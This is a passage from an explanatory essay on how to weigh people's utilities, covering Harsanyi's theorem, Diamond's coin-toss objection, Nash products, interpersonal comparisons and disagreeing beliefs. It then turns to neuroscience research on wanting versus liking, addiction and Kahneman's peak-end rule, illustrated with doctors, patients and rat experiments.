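| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.76 | cure Frank |

All three rows satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Equal weights are only as fair as the scales used to measure each person's utility. Relative utilitarianism sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adds the utilities. Under this rule, if Frank had a mild rash and Eva a fatal illness, his cure would still count for as much as hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with food, where the rule would count someone happy with a cheap diet as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

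Harsanyi's theorem also concerns one profile at a time. If Eva's tastes changed, the theorem would again guarantee that some weights exist, but they might differ from the old ones. Amartya Sen thought an argument for utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of people's utilities. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many profiles at once.

Harsanyi had a different argument for equal weights, the impartial observer theorem. The doctor imagines that she has an equal chance of being Eva or Frank, with that patient's preferences, and asks what she would choose for herself. If she satisfies the axioms of expected utility, she will choose whatever gives the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, a "veil of ignorance" behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. He denied that people who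 don't know their place can assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would protect the worst-off rather than maximize average utility.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that if we drop the equal chances but keep the rest of Harsanyi's argument, impartial observers can disagree about the weights. One may think she is more likely to turn out to be Eva, and another that she is more likely to be Frank. Without an argument for preferring one observer to the other, the weights are as uncertain as before. One could insist on equal chances because people deserve equal concern, but then the equal chances are justified by a moral premise instead of by the observer's ignorance, as Harsanyi's argument intended.

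### Tossing a coin for the drug

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection that applies even if everyone accepts equal weights. Suppose half a course of treatment does nothing, so the doctor can cure only one patient. She could pick one herself or toss a coin.

| | Eva's expected utility | Frank's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure Eva | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cure Frank | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
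| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The sum is the same in every row, so a doctor who ranks the three options by it is indifferent between them. Many people think she should toss the coin, because otherwise one patient has no chance of treatment. Under Harsanyi's assumptions she may toss it, since the toss ties for first place, but she may not prefer it to the other two options.

The obstacle is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with a third, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare. (This differs from Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.) Curing Eva and curing Frank are equally good overall. If we mix each option half and half with curing Frank, one mixture is the coin toss and the other is simply curing Frank, so the axiom requires the coin toss and curing Frank to be equally good.

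Harsanyi would not give up the axiom for moral decisions. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he relied on a close relative, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever happens. He counted it among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". However the coin lands, the doctor will cure one patient and leave the other ill, which is as good as curing Frank outright, so on this view the toss can't add any value.

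A doctor who does prefer the toss also has a problem if the coin lands heads. She must now cure Eva, but she thinks a toss is better than curing Eva outright, so she has the same reason to toss again. She can stop only by keeping to a plan she would no longer choose if she were deciding afresh. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* uses sequences of choices to argue that rationality requires independence, against the common view that some reasonable preferences violate it.

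Diamond's supporters can answer that the outcomes are not the same. If the doctor picks Eva without a toss, Frank loses the drug and also has a grievance. Suppose the grievance lowers his utility by 0.2. Curing Eva outright then has a sum of 0.8, curing Frank outright has the same sum if Eva would feel equally aggrieved, and the toss still has a sum of 1. The doctor now prefers the toss without violating any axiom. This is convincing if patients are worse off for being passed over without a toss. But if we add such a term whenever someone's preferences violate the axiom, the axiom would no longer rule out any preference.

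Some egalitarians would not be satisfied with the coin, because it gives the patients equal chances but still leaves one ill while the other recovers. Mongin and Pivato explain that egalitarians can care about equality ex ante (before the uncertainty resolves) or ex post (afterwards), and that these can conflict. Someone who cares about equality ex post might prefer the same-fate lottery in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem to the opposite-fates one, although each patient has the same chances in both. That person rejects the Pareto condition for lotteries, whereas Diamond's doctor rejects independence.

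### Multiplying instead of adding

The last column of Diamond's table multiplies the patients' expected utilities, and the coin scores highest. The idea of using a product comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. The coin scores 0.25 only if the doctor multiplies the expected utilities before the toss. If she multiplied the patients' actual utilities after the coin landed, she would get 0 whichever way it fell.

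Unlike the sum, the product ranks the options the same way whatever scale we use for each person's utilities. Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten was enough to change the three friends' choice from the film to the club, but it wouldn't change which option has the highest product, because it multiplies every product by ten. However, the ranking now depends on where we put each person's zero. If we add 1 to all of Eva's utilities, which makes no difference to her preferences between lotteries, the products become 0 for curing Eva, 1 for curing Frank and 0.75 for the coin, so curing Frank now ranks first. In bargaining, the outcome without a deal provides a natural zero. In a hospital, "no treatment" might serve as the zero, but the doctor would have to defend that choice.

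Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example that makes the weighted sum look worse. Alice and Bob are dividing some cakes, and each person's utility is proportional to the amount of cake they get. Maximizing the weighted sum gives all the cake to whoever has more weight, even if the difference is slight. With equal weights, every division is equally good, so a tiny extra consideration can shift all the cake from one person to the other. Maximizing the product of their utilities instead gives an even split. With ten cakes, the product is 5 × 5 = 25 for an even split, compared with 9 × 1 = 9 and 10 × 0 = 0 for uneven ones.

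Ngo's example assumes that the tenth cake is as good as the first. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights favour an even split, with a sum of 4.47, over giving everything to one person, with a sum of 3.16. Most goods work roughly this way, so maximizing the sum usually leads to less extreme divisions than in his example. His other objection is harder to answer. Someone has to know Alice's and Bob's utilities to compute a weighted sum, and each of them can gain by exaggerating. He concludes that an agent made of several parties may do better as a coalition whose members each keep some control.

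The mathematician Scott Garrabrant accepts that the product conflicts with the independence axiom and rejects the axiom. In his main example, a couple called Alice and Bob are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of receiving a job offer in California. Moving there would be wonderful for him but no better than Boston for Alice. The following utilities fit this story.

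| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

If California were not a possibility, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta. But suppose they have to plan ahead for the case where the offer does not come. Planning on "California, otherwise Atlanta" gives Alice an expected utility of 0.36 and Bob 0.84, with a product of about 0.30. Planning on "California, otherwise Boston" gives Alice 0.30 and Bob 0.92, with a product of about 0.28. Since Bob already has such good prospects, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, which reverses their preference for Boston and violates independence.

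The usual argument against such preferences is that others can exploit them. Once the job has fallen through, someone could offer the couple a switch to Boston for a small fee, and they would seem to want to accept. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they made a fair plan before they knew how things would turn out and they intend to carry it out.

This makes the couple consistent, but it is hard on Bob, who must move to Atlanta because of a job he did not get. If he could compensate Alice, both might prefer Boston with a payment to her, so Garrabrant has to assume that adequate compensation is impossible. One can also accept the couple's plan as a fair agreement between two people without concluding that rational preferences in general may violate independence.

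Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat her own preferences in the same way. But the case for the coin is weak for Gina. If half-courses don't work and she values her hand and her leg equally, she might toss a coin to end her deliberations. But if she chose her hand without tossing one, she would not have wronged her love of running by denying it a chance. She would lose something she values, as she would if the coin had picked her hand. A person who splits her free evenings between two pursuits doesn't need a fairness rule either, because the fifth evening of piano in a week usually adds less than the first evening of running.

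### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The objections so far have been to Harsanyi's assumptions. Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted those assumptions for the sake of argument and questioned whether the conclusion is utilitarianism. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists hailed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking before Sen argued that they had little relevance to social ethics.

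Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, while Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities derived from choices between lotteries. Eva's utility of 0.6 for a partial recovery means she would trade that recovery for a 60 per cent chance of a cure. But perhaps a partial recovery brings her only 36 per cent of the benefit of a cure, and she rates it at 0.6 because she dislikes risk. Her lottery utilities would then be the square roots of her well-being, since 0.6 is the square root of 0.36. Both sets of numbers put her outcomes in the same order.

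The difference between lottery utility and well-being can change the doctor's decision. Suppose Frank's preferences are the same as Eva's and both patients have equal weight. Giving each of them half a course produces a total lottery utility of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, but a total well-being of only 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. Curing one patient gives a total of 1 on either measure. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the doctor would split the course, while someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would cure one patient.

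Sen wrote that his welfare numbers expressed his own judgements of people's gains and losses, and that he did not have to derive them from anyone's choices between gambles. Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed to rank policies by a weighted sum of lottery utilities, refusing to call those utilities "welfare" was just an elaborate way of hiding that he was a utilitarian.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, takes Harsanyi's side for a different reason. She argues that before the 1940s, words such as "well-being" had no precise cardinal meaning. She compares this with asking whether one cube is twice as big as another. Everyone agrees which cube is bigger, but the question has no answer until we decide whether to compare side length, face area or volume. Similarly, Newton's followers used "mass" for what special relativity later split into two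 quantities, and physicists were free to choose which one to call "mass". If "well-being" was indeterminate in this way, Harsanyi gave the word a more exact meaning rather than confusing two quantities. He then showed that, on that meaning, a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his assumptions.

Greaves's defence works only if people had no better way of measuring how much better one outcome is than another. Eva might insist that her cure would be almost three times as good for her as a partial recovery, and that she would choose the partial recovery only because gambling frightens her. Her claim makes sense, and a doctor could take it seriously. But it gives the doctor no reason to reject the split course unless the doctor also rejects one of Harsanyi's assumptions, which lead to the split whether or not we call the numbers well-being. The dispute is therefore more about whether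 Harsanyi vindicated Bentham than about what the doctor should do.

Greaves accepts a separate objection but sets it aside. Lottery utilities are derived from each person's preferences separately, so they provide no way to compare Eva's well-being with Frank's. Even if the utilities measure well-being, Harsanyi established only that some weighted sum is correct, and utilitarians need the weights to be equal once everyone's well-being is on a common scale.

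### What has to be comparable

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains with cardinal utilities, which measure the sizes of each person's gains, if we cannot compare utilities between people. Adding even one kind of comparison between people removes the impossibility. Sen and other theorists worked out which rules each kind allows.

Suppose the doctor can place both patients on a common scale of well-being. Giving Eva the whole course would leave her at 8 and Frank at 1, while splitting it would leave both at 4. (Eva responds unusually well to the drug.)

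| Rule | What must be comparable | Whole course to Eva (8, 1) | Half each (4, 4) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: largest sum | gains and losses | 9 | 8 | Eva |
| Maximin: highest minimum | levels | 1 | 4 | half each |
| Head count: fewest people below a threshold, here 2 | who is below the threshold | 1 person | nobody | half each |
| Prioritarian: largest sum of square roots | gains, levels and a zero | 3.83 | 4.00 | half each |

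Rawls preferred a refinement of maximin called leximin. If two options are equally good for the worst-off person, leximin compares the second worst-off, and so on. Maximin ranks the outcomes (8, 1) and (5, 1) equally, whereas leximin ranks (8, 1) higher. Leximin needs the same comparisons of levels as maximin.

Prioritarians add up well-being after a transformation that gives extra weight to gains for people who have less. This requires more information than the other rules do. If we raise every figure in the table by 10, the gains, the differences between the patients, and the utilitarian and maximin verdicts all stay the same. But the sums of square roots become 7.56 for giving Eva the whole course and 7.48 for the split, so the prioritarian verdict reverses. Prioritarians therefore need a meaningful zero, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

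If both gains and levels can be meaningfully compared, but there is no such zero, the choice narrows to two kinds of rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem to this effect, published by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers in 1978. They kept Arrow's conditions, with the stronger Pareto condition, and added three others. Swapping people's names must make no difference, people who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the result, and someone who will be best off in any case must not always get their way. The only rules that meet all these conditions are leximin and rules that follow the utilitarian sum except perhaps in ties. The doctor would therefore have to choose between giving Eva the whole course and splitting it, and knowing what can be compared wouldn't be enough to decide which is fairer.

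### Imagining oneself as someone else

All of these rules assume that someone can compare Eva's well-being with Frank's. Hedonists, who identify well-being with pleasure, can in principle look for similarities between the patients' brain states. Anyone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one prefers has a harder task, because each patient's preferences rank only the outcomes for that patient, not how they compare with outcomes for the other.

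Harsanyi's answer was to extend preferences to cover being different people. The doctor imagines partly recovering as Eva, with Eva's preferences, and remaining ill as Frank, with Frank's preferences, and ranks the two situations. Theorists call her ranking of such situations an extended preference. When both situations belong to the same patient, she must follow that patient's own preference. If she can also rank lotteries over such situations, she can use the lottery method to compare gains in utility as well as levels.

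Such preferences may not make sense. Nobody can be both Eva and the doctor. Mongin and Pivato object that a person who sets aside all her own preferences seems to give up her identity, and it is then unclear whose judgement remains. They also doubt that people can empathize fully enough, since no one can take on everything that mattered to Cleopatra or Shakespeare.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, are less worried about this. "John would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus" is good English, and many ordinary preferences also concern things we can't bring about, such as a sick person's preference for having stayed well. Their objection is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same ones if they were fully informed and reflected rationally. But two equally informed and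 rational doctors could still disagree about whether it is worse to be Eva without the drug or Frank without it, if one cares more about pain and the other about dependence on others.

Combining the doctors' extended preferences into one ranking of how well off people are then brings back Arrow's problem. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman examine a proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Adler to count one situation as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree. If people's preferences vary enough, this rule leaves most pairs of situations unranked, including pairs we need to compare to evaluate almost any policy. Greaves and Lederman also prove a variant of Arrow's theorem whose assumptions are weaker than Arrow's original assumptions and more plausible for extended preferences.

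They consider three responses. One is to restrict the profiles of extended preferences that the rule must handle, and another is to allow even the strict comparisons of well-being it produces to be intransitive. They find both unattractive and recommend dropping Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives instead, so that the comparison between Eva and Frank may also depend on how people rank other situations. Dropping this condition is reasonable here because the aim is to find out who is better off, and people's rankings of other lives may be evidence of how strongly they feel.

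That would solve the aggregation problem, but Greaves and Lederman reject the whole approach for other reasons. They argue that its supporters must accept at least one of three consequences: their comparisons conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, a great many pairs of people are incomparable, or the link between preferences and well-being depends on the whole pattern of preferences in an implausible way. A doctor who compares Eva and Frank by their pain, mobility and life expectancy avoids these problems, but she no longer relies only on what they prefer.

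### Are motives easier to compare than people?

Harsanyi's theorem can also apply to one person's values. *A fungibility theorem* gives a related result, concluding that a person with several values should maximise the expected weighted sum of those values, for some set of weights. It argues that if Gina could serve one of her values better without serving the others worse, she would be foolish not to. If she never passes up such an improvement, and can choose lotteries as well as certain outcomes, her choice will always have the highest weighted sum for some weights. This argument for adopting weights does not assume that she already satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

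Gina has advantages over Eva and Frank's doctor. She knows from experience what both playing the piano and running are like. She doesn't need to imagine being someone else, so she avoids the puzzles about identity. She also makes choices that involve both motives, which lets her measure how much she values one relative to the other. If she would be indifferent between saving her hand for certain and a 70 per cent chance of saving her leg, with a 30 per cent chance of saving neither, her hand is worth 0.7 of her leg to her. We can't run the same test on Eva and Frank, because no single person gains from both cures.

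But this test records Gina's overall preference, which the weighted sum was supposed to produce. If she can already answer confidently, the weights only restate her decision. They can still help check whether her choices are consistent, or extend them to a new case, such as a drug that saves most of one limb and a little of the other. If she is too torn to answer, there is no overall preference for the test to record. Her answer might also be different after a good concert than after a good run, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either answer.

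The numbers for each motive are less reliable than Eva's and Frank's because, as in Dana's case, nobody can offer a lottery to a single motive. As with people, one can compare either levels or gains. Someone who refuses to let any part of her life fall below a certain level is comparing levels, while someone who will give up one pursuit for a large enough gain in another is comparing gains.

The principle that everyone counts equally also has no equivalent for motives. A doctor who can't tell which patient would benefit more can fall back on equal weights and explain to both patients why she did. Gina has no similar reason to weight the piano and running equally, and if she did, the result would depend on how finely she divided her motives, as it did for Dana's sense of duty. She can probably compare how strongly she feels about two things more easily than a doctor can compare two patients'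 feelings, but justifying the weights is harder for her.

### When beliefs differ

Eva, Frank and their doctor have agreed about every probability so far. When people disagree about probabilities, the Pareto condition can lead to terrible choices. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated this in 2004 with a duel. Two men are each 85 per cent sure of winning. Winning is worth +1, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. Each man therefore expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from fighting, so he prefers to fight. The Pareto condition then implies that fighting is better overall.

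Yet both men want to fight only because they disagree about who will win. One will win and the other will lose, so an observer who gives them equal weight expects a total utility of −4, whatever probability she assigns to each result. To approve of the duel, she would have to give one man more than five times the weight of the other and be confident that he would win.

Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. Suppose that everyone, including the observer, maximises expected utility by their own probabilities, and the observer always follows unanimous preferences. If no one's probabilities are a mixture of other people's, the observer's utilities must match one person's. If the same is true of people's utilities, her probabilities must also match one person's. The stronger Pareto condition in the modern form of Harsanyi's theorem rules out even these dictatorships, because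 the observer would be indifferent whenever the dictator was, even if other people had a preference.

Harsanyi's theorem therefore depends on shared beliefs. Mongin and Pivato consider this a more serious problem than Sen's objection, since economists usually treat differing probabilities as the normal case. They distinguish two ways of respecting unanimity. We can follow people's agreement about prospects, before the uncertainty resolves, or only their agreement about final outcomes. We can do both if people share the same probabilities, but otherwise we must choose or find a compromise.

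Many people will want to reject the requirement to follow agreement about prospects. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that each person is the authority on his or her own tastes, but not on facts. A doctor should respect Frank's preference for being tired over being in pain, but she need not defer to his false belief that the drug works better at full moon. If a different false belief leads Eva to make the same request, their agreement doesn't strengthen the case for granting it.

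As a compromise, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to all the events that affect the outcomes under comparison. If two duellists both think a coin is fair and agree to bet on it, the observer must endorse the bet. She need not endorse the duel, even if both men agree to it, because they disagree about who is likely to win. Together with expected utility theory, this restricted condition implies that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and that overall probabilities are a weighted average of individual ones. If the observer gives both duellists' beliefs equal weight, she thinks each man has a 50 per cent chance of winning, expects a total utility of −4 and advises against fighting.

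The AI researcher Andrew Critch kept the full Pareto condition and applied it to plans that unfold over time. In his setting, two people with different beliefs jointly instruct an agent, such as an AI system. They want a plan that no other plan improves on for both of them, each judging by their own probabilities. Critch showed that in such a plan, the weights on their utilities must change as the agent observes what happens, shifting toward whoever predicted the observations better.

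Suppose Eva and Frank jointly instruct a clinic about how to distribute future supplies of the drug, with equal initial weights. Eva thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a new supplier will deliver by June, while Frank thinks it is 30 per cent. Instructions for what to do after a delivery matter to each of them in proportion to how likely they think it is, so the plan must weight Eva's utility there by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Frank's by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the supplier doesn't deliver, the same calculation gives Eva 0.125 and Frank 0.875.

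Both have reason to accept these terms in advance. By her own probabilities, Eva expects an average weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. By his, Frank expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, also about 0.69. Each expects to gain influence, just as each duellist expected to win, so their agreement amounts to a bet with future influence as the stake.

If two investors made such a bet with their own money, the loser would have little to complain about. The bet is harder to defend in a clinic, where Frank would have less claim on the drug because he misjudged a supplier, though he is as ill as before. Critch's weights combine how much someone's preferences count with how accurate their forecasts have been, and these are easier to separate within one person. If Gina's forecasts have been too hopeful whenever she was thinking about running, she has reason to trust those forecasts less,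 but not to care less about running.

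## Wanting without liking: which signal shows what is good for a person

The doctor who adds up Eva's and Frank's utilities derives the numbers from their choices, so she assumes that both patients choose what is good for them. Dana, who craves her phone but would enjoy a concert more, shows why this assumption is risky. A friend who has to plan an evening for Dana and can't ask her could go by what she usually does when she is free, by what she has enjoyed, or by what she would choose if she knew all the facts and thought calmly. These signals normally agree, and psychologists long took wanting and liking for a single state, until experiments on rats separated the two.

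### How to tell wanting from liking

In the 1980s, the leading theory of reward was the neuroscientist Roy Wise's theory that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Animals work less for food when a drug blocks their dopamine, and rats that lose almost all of it starve with food in front of them. The psychologist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed the theory too. But a rat that ignores its food may have stopped enjoying it or may only have stopped seeking it, and we can't distinguish the two by measuring how much it eats.

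A rat's face can show whether it likes a taste. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats react in much the same way. An experimenter can run a solution through a tube into a rat's mouth, film the animal and count its reactions in slow motion. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as liking, while gapes and chin rubs count as disgust. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that this measures liking better than watching what a rat eats, because a rat that has to walk up to its food and swallow it must want the food as well as like it.

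Researchers measure wanting by how much an animal eats, how quickly it approaches and how hard it works. They can also ask people to rate their craving and enjoyment. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson use the term incentive salience for the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, and hedonic impact for the pleasure of getting the reward. Incentive salience is narrower than wanting in the everyday sense. Dana can want to visit her aunt, and put the visit in her diary, without feeling any pull. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* notes, Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean only the pull.

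### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons and gave ten others a harmless solution. They fed the poisoned rats by tube and analysed only the 12 that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the tests. These rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in one of the two relevant brain areas and 74 per cent in the other. Three had lost about 99 per cent or more in both. Yet when sugar solution reached their mouths, the 12 rats showed about as many liking reactions as the healthy rats, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution.

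Licking might be a brainstem reflex that continues after the rest of the brain has lost its capacity for pleasure. To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave the rats a pleasant new taste and then made them ill. Healthy rats learn to dislike such a taste, but rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain can't. The rats without dopamine learned to dislike it, and their reactions changed from liking to disgust. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, also increased their liking reactions, as it does in healthy rats.

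The experiment could have missed a moderate loss of pleasure, because the most severely depleted group had only three rats. But other evidence supports its conclusion. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice that lack dopamine because of a genetic change. When given caffeine to make them active, they still learned where to find food in a maze, and they used what they had learned once a drug restored their dopamine. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek out such things.

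### Raising dopamine

If dopamine drives only wanting, more of it should make animals seek food harder without enjoying it more. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus in rats, which activates dopamine neurons among others. The rats ate avidly during the stimulation, but they showed no more liking reactions to food than before, and if anything more disgust. Hunger, by contrast, increases both eating and liking.

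In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards* (2003), Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that raises dopamine between neurons by about 70 per cent. The mutants ate more than normal mice and ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses, but they did not show more liking reactions to sugar. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites both human and animal studies to support the view that changing dopamine does not reliably change liking.

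Researchers agree less about what the extra dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* argues that it does not make a favourite food more attractive. When food is free, animals prefer the same foods whatever their dopamine level, and their behaviour differs only when they have to work for the food they prefer. Dopamine may therefore affect how hard an animal is willing to work rather than how much it wants a particular food. On either account, someone who judged a rat's pleasure by how hard it worked would be wrong.

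### A cue for something disgusting

A rat's wanting could still depend on its memory of past pleasure, even if dopamine plays no part in the pleasure itself. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. Each time a metal lever slid into the cage, a rat got a squirt of solution three times as salty as seawater. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

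The experimenters then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. The next day the lever appeared without salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They did this the first time they saw the lever after the injections, before they'd had a chance to learn that salt now tasted good. When the rats were given salt again, they showed 40 times as many liking reactions as before. Once their sodium was back to normal, they lost most of their interest in the lever.

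Every rat's memories of the salt were bad, so this experiment separates wanting from the memory of pleasure. It doesn't separate wanting from liking, because the two changed together and most of the rats showed liking reactions to the lever itself. Dopamine neuron activity changes in a similar way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that this activity dropped below normal when rats tasted salt, but that in rats short of sodium it rose to higher peaks than sugar had produced in earlier work.

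This favours choice as a guide for anyone deciding on another's behalf. A keeper who watched what the rats approached would have given them the salt they needed, but one who went by their past enjoyment would have withheld it.

### A rod that hurts

The opposite case is an animal that seeks something harmful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make neurons in rats' amygdala, a region deep in the brain, respond to light. A laser switched the neurons on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, kept away from it and often tried to bury it. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, so the shocks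 evidently still hurt, but they soon went back. When the experimenters put a large block in the way, the rats climbed over it to reach the rod.

The same stimulation could also determine which of two pleasant things a rat pursued. Control rats chose sugar and cocaine about equally often, while rats that received laser stimulation with one of them chose that one 87 per cent of the time.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, traced the effect to amygdala neurons that carry a particular dopamine receptor. Rats took about 14 shocks a day when a laser stimulated only these neurons, and about two when the laser was off. Controls took fewer than two.

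Enjoyment of the laser can't fully explain why the rats put up with the shocks. Nguyen and Berridge tested this by letting them switch the laser on without the rod. About 60 per cent did so, some of them very often. The others never did, yet they had still taken nearly 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for the rats that did. The smaller group had only four rats, so we can't rule out that enjoyment added something.

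The rats' behavior also does not show that they wanted pain. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have been attracted to the rod as an object rather than to the shock. But Warlow and colleagues found that the laser did not make rats seek a nearly identical rod without current, so the shock seems to have contributed in some way.

Only laboratory experiments switch on a rat's amygdala when it sees a rod. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that keeping wanting and liking together has an evolutionary advantage. If genes specify a goal such as food, the same specification can make an animal both work for the food and enjoy getting it, which is simpler than specifying each separately. This is a good reason to treat choice as a reliable guide to what is good for a person in ordinary conditions, but a weaker one when the choice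 involves drugs, slot machines or phones, which our ancestors never encountered.

### Wanting in addiction

Addiction is the main human application of the distinction between wanting and liking. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated doses of a drug can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to the drug and to reminders of it. This sensitisation lasts for years and increases wanting but not liking. The theory would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends, and why some take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much.

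*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence from people. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted to alcohol reported wanting it more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge on food. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both doses were worthless and that they were pressing the two buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

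The oldest rival theory is that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people relapse after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is addictive even though quitting it causes only mild symptoms. Other researchers describe addiction as a habit that runs automatically, like lighting a cigarette after a meal. That doesn't fit someone who has to solve new problems every day to find money, a dealer and a safe place.

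Some critics deny that addiction is compulsive, because addicts respond to incentives and often quit. Robinson and Berridge accept both facts, and add that only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. They reply that a strong urge can work through choice instead of overriding it. A starving person can refuse food even ten times, but few could refuse it every time. This reply is plausible, but it makes compulsion a matter of degree and gives no test for when an urge is too strong to count as an ordinary preference.

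Another critic objected that drug users don't seem to lose their pleasure in drugs. The theory predicts only that wanting will outgrow liking, not that liking will fade, though Robinson and Berridge admit that a graph in their 1993 paper encouraged the misunderstanding. These answers come from Robinson and Berridge, who have a stake in their own theory. Still, the drinkers are a useful warning for Dana's friend, because someone may enjoy a thing as much as ever and pursue it far more than the enjoyment warrants. Learning that Dana likes her phone would therefore not show that she spends the right amount of time on it.

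### Three kinds of utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a related distinction for people. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, experienced utility is how it feels while it lasts, and remembered utility is how she rates it afterwards. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed calculating an episode's experienced utility from how each moment feels, so that a pain of constant strength counts twice as much if it lasts twice as long.

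People can remember a longer painful experience as less bad than a shorter one. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to a still unpleasant 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

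Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 at first and 6 during the extra half-minute.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 8 for 60 seconds | 8 for 60 seconds, then 6 for 30 |
| Total (pain × seconds) | 480 | 660 |
| Average of worst and final moments | 8 | 7 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more. But people's memories of an episode depend mostly on its worst and final moments and very little on its length, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. Judged by those moments, the long trial is better.

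Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, found the same pattern in 154 people who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedures lasted 4 to 67 minutes, but their length hardly affected how bad patients later said they had been. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant than the other patients did, at 4.4 compared with 4.9 out of 10, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another in later years.

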